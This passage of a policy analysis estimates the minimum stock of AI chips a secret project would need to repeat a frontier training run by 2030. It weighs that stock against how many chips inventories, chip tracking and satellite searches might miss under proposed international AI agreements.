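The minimum stock is a product of factors, so a twofold error in any one of them changes the answer twofold. An analyst who assumes 35% utilisation when the true figure is 17.5% will underestimate the stock by half, as will one who thinks the run is half its real size. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore move the estimate most.

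### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input to the middle case for 2030, in which 6,300 packages complete the published target in 30 days. The ranges come from "How much computation today's frontier run takes", "Extending chip performance to 2030", "How much of the stated speed training achieves" and "When better methods reduce the computation needed".

| Input | Range | Packages | Span |
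|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods, if the aim is an equally capable model | 3-fold a year for four years, or none | 78–6,300 | 81-fold |
| Target | 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6,300–63,000 | 10-fold |
| Duration | 90 to 14 days | 2,100–14,000 | 6.4-fold |
| Speed of the 2030 chip | 142 to 35 petaFLOP/s | 3,900–16,000 | 4.1-fold |
| Utilisation | 50% to 20% | 4,400–11,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Number format | FP4 gain of 1.4, or none | 4,500–6,300 | 1.4-fold |
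| Roadmap delay | None, or one year | 6,300–8,600 | 1.4-fold |

Better training methods have by far the largest effect on the estimate, and their rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. Over four years, the slow rate would cut the computation needed about 10-fold, to 600 packages' worth, and the fast rate would cut it almost 800-fold, to 8 packages' worth.

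Duration has the third-largest effect, but it is a chosen value, such as 30 days, not an uncertain one. An estimate should therefore state the duration and leave it out of the error range.

The range for chip speed already covers a one-year delay, so treating the delay as a separate uncertainty would count it twice. In the high case, where chips improve faster, losing a year changes the estimate 1.6-fold instead of 1.4-fold, but the result is still well inside the 35–142 range.

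The format row covers only the gain from FP4 over FP8. A party that couldn't train in FP8 would need more packages, and that increase would be much bigger than the saving from FP4. On a chip with Rubin's ratio of FP8 to 16-bit throughput, a 16-bit run at the same utilisation would need about 28,000 packages.

This ranking applies only to the minimum stock. When Epoch AI varied the inputs to its forecast of how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, it found that hardware efficiency and training time hardly mattered. It put the uncertainty in those two inputs at a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in the largest training run. However, its investment scenarios for 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of only 33. Investment doesn't appear in the minimum-stock formula, so chip speed ranks higher here.

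### Combining the ranges

The simplest way to combine the uncertainties is to set every assumption to the value that gives the lowest estimate, then to the value that gives the highest. A 30-day run needs 1,900 packages with the published target, the fastest chip, 50% utilisation and the full FP4 gain. It needs 276,000, about 140 times as many, with the extrapolated target, the slowest chip, 20% utilisation and no FP4 gain.

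That range is too wide for most purposes, because the estimate reaches either end only if four independent guesses are all wrong in the same direction. If each value had a 1-in-20 chance of being at least as extreme as the favourable end of its range, the chance of all four being that extreme would be 1 in 160,000.

A better method treats each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large steps. Independent errors then partly cancel. The calculation takes four steps:

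1. For each input, divide the top of the range by the bottom and take the base-10 logarithm. For chip speed, 142 / 35 = 4.06, and the logarithm is 0.608.
2. Square the logarithms and add them up.
3. Take the square root of the sum, and raise 10 to that power. This is the combined span.
4. Divide and multiply the central estimate by the square root of the span to get the two ends.

| Input | Span | Logarithm | Square | Share of the total |
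|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 65% |
| Chip speed | 4.06 | 0.608 | 0.370 | 24% |
| Utilisation | 2.5 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 10% |
| Number format | 1.4 | 0.146 | 0.021 | 1% |
| Total | | | 1.550 | |

The square root of 1.550 is 1.245, and 10 to that power is about 18, which is the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% interval. The central estimate uses the geometric midpoint of each input's range, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. These midpoints are a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a chip with 70 petaFLOP/s, 32% utilisation and an FP4 gain of 1.18, and together they give about 23,000 packages. The 90% interval runs from 5,500 to 97,000 packages.

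Small uncertainties add little to the estimate's overall range. Using the theoretical FP4 gain of 2 instead of 1.4 would widen the range only from 18-fold to 19-fold. Knowing the utilisation exactly would narrow it to 15-fold, and knowing the speed of the 2030 chip would narrow it to 12-fold. Research into the size of recent training runs would reduce the uncertainty more than either.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Anthropic used at the end of 2024 provides a check on the method. Epoch AI divided a spending rate of $2.73–4.47 billion a year (90% interval) by a price of $1.51–2.52 per chip-hour. The intervals have spans of 1.64 and 1.67. Multiplying these spans gives 2.7, while the four steps give 2.04. Epoch AI's simulation produced an interval of 145,000 to 298,000 H100-equivalents, a span of 2.06.

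The target is the weakest part of the combined interval because its range mixes the choice of training run with uncertainty about the run's size. Someone deciding how accurate an inventory must be will usually know which run they're worried about, but not exactly how large it was. The next table therefore treats each target separately. It allows a factor of 3 in either direction for the estimate of Grok 4's computation, and adds the uncertainty in yearly growth for the extrapolated target. It also includes a legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is known exactly.

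| Target | Central estimate | 90% interval | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the published and extrapolated targets | 23,000 | 5,500–97,000 | 18-fold |
| Published target | 7,300 | 1,800–29,000 | 16-fold |
| Extrapolated target | 73,000 | 18,000–300,000 | 17-fold |
| Legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP | 15,000 | 6,200–34,000 | 5.5-fold |

The central estimate for the published target is slightly above the middle case of 6,300, mainly because the midpoint chip is slower than 87 petaFLOP/s. The last row shows that if an agreement sets a numerical limit, its designers can calculate the chip stock that would break it about three times as precisely as the stock that would repeat a rival's secret recipe.

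All of these figures assume a 30-day run. For the first row, a 90-day run would need 1,800 to 32,000 packages, and a 14-day run would need 12,000 to 210,000. In H100-equivalents, the first row's 30-day interval is 240,000 to 2.9 million, only a 12-fold span, because it doesn't depend on the speed of the 2030 chip.

The estimate is far more uncertain for a party that only wants an equally capable model. Adding four years of progress at 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year widens the interval to 25 to 2,600 packages, a span of about 100-fold. The calculation uses a slightly narrower range of rates, because the source reports 1.8 to 5.3 as a 95% interval.

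### Correlated inputs

Errors cancel in this way only if the inputs are independent, and some of them probably aren't. The clearest example is number format and utilisation, because switching to FP4 doubles a chip's peak but lowers its utilisation. An analyst who allows for both a doubled peak and utilisation of up to 50% includes a case where every chip delivers its full FP8 peak, which no large run has come near.

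The range of 1.0 to 1.4 avoids this error because it describes the gain in delivered speed. Epoch AI similarly starts its forecast from a single delivered speed for the H100, about 495 trillion useful operations a second. That speed could mean 16-bit training at 50% utilisation or 8-bit training at 25%.

Utilisation may also fall as chips get faster, as it did from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. If this happens with the fastest 2030 chips, the lowest stock estimates are too low.

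Larger training runs may have lower utilisation, since newer runs include more reinforcement learning. Dean assumed 35% utilisation in pretraining and 20% in post-training, and expected post-training to take 60% of a leading company's training computation in 2026. If that 60% refers to chip time, average utilisation would be 26%. A party repeating a late-2026 run could therefore need more operations and get fewer from each chip.

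To include a correlation, an analyst multiplies the two logarithms together, then multiplies by 2 and by the strength of the correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The analyst adds the result to the sum of squares if the two errors push the stock in the same direction, and subtracts it if they push in opposite directions. Epoch AI uses a strength of 0.5 for some related inputs, such as a company's spending in two consecutive years, but that value is only a guess here.

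| Assumption | Span | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 18-fold | 5,500–97,000 |
| Faster chips have lower utilisation | 14-fold | 6,200–86,000 |
| Larger runs have lower utilisation | 25-fold | 4,600–115,000 |
| Both | 20-fold | 5,100–104,000 |

The two effects nearly cancel, so assuming independence adds little error unless an analyst has good reason to believe in only one of them.

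A roadmap delay would reduce both the speed of each chip and the size of the largest training run, so it matters less when the target is the largest run at the time than when the target is fixed. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest run grows about 3-fold a year and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. If chips failed to improve for a year while spending kept rising, the largest run would be about 1.3 times smaller than expected. Each chip would also be about 1.4 times slower than expected, so the number needed to match that run would barely change. A fixed target would take about 1.4 times as many chips. Epoch AI notes that investment and hardware progress could affect each other in other ways, which it doesn't model.

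### Working backwards from 1,000 and 100,000 chips

An inspector may care less about the best estimate than about whether the stock could be very small or is certain to be large. Starting again from the middle case, the table shows how far a single input would have to change for the stock to reach 1,000 packages for the published target, or 100,000 for the extrapolated one.

| Input changed | For 1,000 packages, published target | For 100,000 packages, extrapolated target |
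|---|---|---|
| Duration | 190 days | 19 days |
| FP8 peak of the chip | 550 petaFLOP/s | 55 petaFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | Impossible | 22% |
| Size of the run | 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Repeating the published run in a month with fewer than 1,000 chips is very unlikely. Even with every input at its most favourable value, the estimate is 1,900 chips. A chip with 550 petaFLOP/s would be as fast as 31 Rubins, and reaching that speed by 2030 would take 2.5-fold growth each year from the announced Rubin Ultra. The realistic way to use fewer than 1,000 chips is to take longer. Just over 58 days would be enough with the fastest chip, 50% utilisation and the full FP4 gain. With the high-case chip and the usual 35% utilisation in FP8, it would take about 116 days.

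Fewer than 1,000 chips would be enough for a party that only wants to match Grok 4. The computation required would have to fall 6.3-fold, which takes 20 months at 3-fold a year and a little over three years at 1.8-fold a year. At either rate, this would happen well before the end of 2030.

The extrapolated target could easily require more than 100,000 packages. Utilisation at the low end of its range would be enough to push the requirement that high, and so would a chip only somewhat slower than the middle case. The interval for that target implies about a one in three chance of needing more than 100,000 packages. For the published target, the chance is around one in a thousand, though probabilities that small depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Even with the slowest chip and 20% utilisation, the published run needs only 28,000 packages to finish in 30 days, and a party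 would need 100,000 only to finish it in about eight days.

If the target moves with the frontier, the required stock stays above 100,000 packages under every combination of assumptions considered. If the largest run of 2030 reaches 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, matching it in a month takes at least 270,000 packages, even with the most favourable value for every other assumption.

### How published forecasts express uncertainty

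The ranges in published estimates mean different things, so their widths are not directly comparable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed given amounts of training computation. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and reported the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Two sources put the yearly growth in AI computing at 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and used 4.1-fold. They call this weighting subjective and also show results for other weightings.

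They also had to turn ranges into distributions. For the share of a year's training computation that goes to the largest run, they used a range of 5–50% and set the standard deviation at a quarter of its width on a logarithmic scale, which makes it roughly a 95% range. If the four ranges for the minimum stock were also 95% ranges, the 90% interval for the stock would shrink from an 18-fold span to an 11-fold span (7,100 to 75,000 packages). An analyst's confidence in the ends of each range therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty in chip speed.

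Epoch AI reports 80% intervals, which are narrower still. At that level, the combined interval for the minimum stock would be 7,600 to 71,000. Epoch AI also uses scenarios for three inputs, including investment, that are easy to interpret and have a relatively large effect on its results. It puts intervals only on the other inputs. Separate intervals for the published and extrapolated targets follow the same approach.

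The table shows several published ranges next to the range for the minimum stock. The MiniMax figure is for Hailuo 02, one of the company's video models.

| Estimate | Range | Span |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.25–2.19 million H100-equivalents | 1.8-fold |
| Google DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.01–2.55 million H100-equivalents | 2.5-fold |
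| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 45–148 | 3.3-fold |
| Chips smuggled to China (Epoch AI) | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents | 5.5-fold |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, across scenarios (Epoch AI) | 61–528 | 8.7-fold |
| MiniMax's computing cost for one model (Epoch AI) | $5–51 million | 10-fold |
| Minimum stock in 2030 | 5,500–97,000 packages | 18-fold |

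Estimates of existing stocks are the most precise because companies disclose some of the figures behind them. For example, Epoch AI used OpenAI's published power capacity to estimate its stock at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and could check this against a second estimate of 1.64 million based on OpenAI's cloud spending. The minimum stock depends on the size of the training run, which is secret, and on a chip that doesn't exist yet, so a wider range is reasonable.

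Kumar and Manning tested their intervals by applying the model to 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell inside them. However, they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, which weakens the test. Their intervals also don't account for the many smaller models missing from the database they used. The interval for the minimum stock is also incomplete, because it assumes a single site and no spare chips. Allowing for a 30% penalty for split sites would raise both ends by 30%.

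Dean gave single figures instead of intervals and described his confidence in each part of his forecast in words, from "uncertain but informed" to "a best guess". Those labels can't go into a calculation, but his figures are still useful for testing whether a range is wide enough. In April 2025 he projected a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times the extrapolated target, finishing in March 2027. Repeating it would take about 250,000 middle-case packages, far above the top of the combined interval.

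## Comparing the estimate with the chips that could be hidden

A secret project needs about 280,000 H100-equivalents to repeat the published target in 30 days. An inventory can rule that out only if the chips it misses add up to less than that. Based on public figures, the number an agreement might miss is close to the number a project needs, so fairly small changes in the assumptions can change which is larger.

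### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total from Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though it is a judgement about how much more tracing could achieve rather than a count of missing chips.

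Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether the 20.2 million are packages or H100-equivalents. They probably mean H100-equivalents, because they compare the total with Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which gives sizes in that unit. Epoch AI also uses H100-equivalents to measure chip owners' computing capacity, although the total doesn't appear on its explanatory page. The comparisons below therefore treat the figure as H100-equivalents. If it counts packages instead, a million missing chips would equal 660,000 H100-equivalents if all were Trainium2s, or 2.5 million if all were GB200s. Either amount is more than twice the amount required for the published target.

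Most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. According to Epoch AI, the "other" category includes dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories, firms that buy their own hardware, and government-backed projects. The largest of the small cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres, enough to power about 600,000 H100s or GB200s equivalent to about a million H100s. CoreWeave alone could therefore account for between a sixth and a third of the category.

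An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Both projects relied on public information and looked only for large systems, so the other 85% or so is mostly unlocated rather than hidden. Locating a much larger share under an agreement would require the makers' delivery records and the owners' cooperation.

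Those records would also have to be up to date. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the maker books the revenue, which can happen when the hardware reaches a server assembler. Installing it can take weeks or months more. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the computing power of new chips, it gains about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a month. The chips in transit at any moment could therefore amount to several times the stock a secret project needs.

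Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese total unless the user chooses to include them. NVIDIA sold these chips to someone, so the default figures probably count them under other owners. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled stock at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end would be just enough for the published target if a single project controlled all of them.

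### The share that an agreement might miss

The most specific public estimate of how many chips an agreement would miss comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, says the two countries could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of these chips in data centres too large to hide and trace the rest through the records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

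The project itself estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of that range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare.

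The table shows how long different hidden stocks would take to complete the two targets, at 35% utilisation in FP8. The last two rows use a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, the figure the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029. The present stock would reach that size in two and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold each year.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Published target | Extrapolated target |
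|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 20.2 million | 20,000 | 14 months | 11 years |
| 1.5% of 20.2 million | 300,000 | 4 weeks | 9 months |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit | 1 million | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| 0.1% of 200 million | 200,000 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1.5% of 200 million | 3 million | 3 days | 4 weeks |

With today's stock, the chips missed by an excellent inventory would take more than a year to reach the published target, while those missed by a good one would take four weeks. If the stock were ten times larger, even an excellent inventory would miss enough chips to reach the target in six weeks. Missing the same percentage of chips therefore gives a weaker guarantee as the stock grows. To keep a hidden stock below 280,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could miss 1.4% of the chips today but only 0.14% of a stock of 200 million.

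The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. That stock would complete the published target in six days and the extrapolated one in eight weeks.

These times are all imprecise. Grok 4's run could have been three times larger or smaller than the estimate, so the four weeks in the second row could be anywhere from nine days to twelve weeks. Training would take longer if the chips were split between sites, and a party that only wanted an equally capable model would need much less time.

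The result also depends on whether the percentage is of China's chips or the world's. *Introducing Plan A* at one point describes the missing 1.5% as a share of China's chips, while the AI Futures Project's range is a share of the world's. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies have 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5% of those would give a project about 17,000, enough to reach the published target in 16 months. Hiding 1.5% of the world's stock would mean diverting more than a quarter of the Chinese total. That seems like a lot to lose track of, although smuggled chips would make the fraction smaller.

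In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that an agreement could reach this level of coverage soon. He points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists many essential verification systems that don't exist yet, and that some of the core work hasn't started or is behind schedule. Each country would also have to trust the other's initial declaration of how many chips it has. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one to two years, and Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion.

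Friedman's objection is partly about a different problem, because much of the missing technology would check what declared chips are doing, while the share of chips that could be hidden depends on sales records, declarations and searches. But an inventory that starts from a false declaration could miss far more than 1.5%, and the percentages above assume that this doesn't happen.

### Which chips a secret project could hold

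The minimum stock of 6,300 packages in 2030 is based on the party obtaining 2030 chips. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, a secret project has only the chips it acquired before tracking began. Its best chips are from the last generation to have reached customers in large numbers by then.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones, because so few companies can make them. For example, only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

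The next table shows how the start of tracking changes the stock for the published target in 30 days.

| Tracking begins | Newest chip available in quantity | Packages | Power of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Blackwell | 110,000 | 230 MW |
| End of 2027 | Rubin | 31,500 | 99 MW |
| End of 2028 | Rubin Ultra, if it ships with four dies | 16,000 | 75 MW |
| Not before the end of 2030 | 2030 chip, middle case | 6,300 | 25–31 MW |

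A stock hidden at the end of 2026 might contain a few Rubins, but it would probably also contain many older chips. If H100s supplied half the computing power and Blackwells the other half, the project would need about 139,000 H100s and 55,000 Blackwells, or 194,000 packages in total.

If chip tracking starts in 2026 rather than after 2030, a secret project would therefore need at least 17 times as many packages and seven to nine times as much power. This advantage lasts as long as the tracking continues. In 2030 the project would still need 110,000 Blackwells, no matter how fast the chips in declared data centres had become.

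An early start also limits how much computing power there is to hide, because the world's stock is still small. The relevant start date is when reliable records begin, which may be before or after governments sign. The AI Futures Project's range assumes a year of diversion before the deal, so sales records from that year would be as useful as tracking afterwards.

Chips also wear out. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario believes, without giving a source, that most fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a secret project that couldn't replace them. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 41% would still work after four years. A project would then have to start with about 270,000 Blackwells to have 110,000 left.

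Tracking would have to be very accurate to keep these benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that stealing chips, for example during transport, gets easier when a violation requires fewer of them. One middle-case chip from 2030 does the work of 17 Blackwells, so losing 1,000 of these chips from tracked production in 2030 would be as serious as losing about 17,000 Blackwells.

### Which sites outsiders can find

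Missing some chips in an inventory may not matter if inspectors can find the building that holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reveal data centres above about 10 MW fairly reliably but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is cooling, because a 10 MW site needs an unusually large cooling plant for its fairly small building. A 1 MW site has much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

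The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which correctly identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it provides little evidence about that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

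Electricity records can narrow a search, but a large, steady load doesn't identify an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power continuously. At 0.1 MW, there are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

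All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors can't fully rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They stress that the effects of concealment are very uncertain and that they haven't studied them in depth. A site of 100,000 would complete the published target in 12 weeks, while one of 10,000 would take more than two years.

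For a 30-day run, every stock in the last table needs more than 10 MW, the limit for sites that nobody has tried to hide. The Blackwell stock needs 230 MW, which is 23 times the limit, and the middle-case stock needs about three times the limit. A slower run needs less power, so the next table shows what a 10 MW site could do with each generation of chips. It counts only the power used by the computing equipment, and cooling would make the runs somewhat longer.

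| Chips on a 10 MW site | H100-equivalents | Time for the published target |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7,000 | 3.3 years |
| Blackwell | 12,000 | 23 months |
| Rubin | 28,000 | 10 months |
| 2030 chip, middle case | 90,000–110,000 | 11–13 weeks |

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about right for H100s and Blackwells but too low for later chips. A site's visible signs depend on its heat, so as chips become more efficient, a 10 MW site can hold more computing power without becoming easier to detect. By 2030 it could hold about ten times as much as their conversion implies.

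This gives inspectors another reason to start tracking early. At a site small enough to escape satellite searches, a secret project limited to Blackwells would need almost two years to repeat the training run, long enough for whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or hardware failures to end it. With 2030 chips, the same run would take about three months. An accurate inventory also limits the total number of hidden chips across all sites, whereas searches work one site at a time.

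### The limits in published proposals

The table lists the training prohibitions that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, with the number of Blackwells that could reach each prohibited size in 30 days. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre all date from 2025, as does the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Prohibited above | Proposed by | Blackwells | Power | Share of 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
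|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 220 | 0.5 MW | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,200 | 5 MW | 0.03% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 220,000 | 460 MW | 2.8% |

An inventory that misses 1.5% of today's chips would leave too few hidden to break the highest limit in 30 days, but hundreds of times as many as it would take to break the lowest. Satellite searches have the same weakness, because a site that could break either of the two lower limits in a month would draw less than 10 MW.

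Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre would prohibit those above 10²⁰. If those limits refer to dense FP8 speed, they correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s, or 2,000 and 20,000 Blackwells. Licensing would begin at a hundredth of those speeds.

The strictest hardware rule is Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored group. Under their 16-bit definition, four Rubins reach that limit. A single middle-case chip from 2030 would exceed it if the ratio between its performance in different number formats stayed the same as Rubin's. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kW, so no search from outside could be expected to find them. Enforcing a rule this strict depends almost entirely on declarations, sales records and tracking, with searches as a backup for larger violations.

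The low limit is still useful because better training methods will reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, and a treaty that already covers small groups of chips won't need renegotiating each time that happens. The limit also makes a large hidden stock harder to assemble, because every group of chips that goes into it is already a violation.

### Whether a state would try

People disagree about whether any government would build a hidden stock of chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argues that countries willing to accept such a strict agreement would fear advanced AI, and so would not want to build it secretly. The commenter doubts that anyone except the United States and China could run a project with 100,000 hidden chips, puts the chance that espionage would expose one at over 70%, and thinks the other side would then probably bomb it.

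Another participant replies that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If both countries believed that AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power over the other by building a somewhat better AI than the limit allows. The first commenter answers that states sometimes keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them.

How much a hidden project could gain depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Plan A would let declared projects continue under inspection, with far more chips than any hidden project. The scenario gives its secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, half of which are used for AI research and development. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A member of the AI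 Futures Project says that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give a lot under a long shutdown, when nobody else would be advancing.

The commenter who expects states to comply draws the opposite conclusion. Under Plan A, a country that secretly built a better AI could run it on the huge number of chips and robots the agreement had allowed. After a shutdown that destroyed most chips and chip factories, the same AI would have much less to work with. This argument is about what a secret project could do once it was ahead, while the other is about how easily it could get ahead, so both are plausible.

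The 70% chance of exposure is a guess, and the commenter doesn't say how long the project would last. If it applied to a year-long project with the same risk every month, a one-month project would have about a 10% chance of exposure. A real project would last longer than its training run because it would need preparation, and older, slower chips would make both longer.
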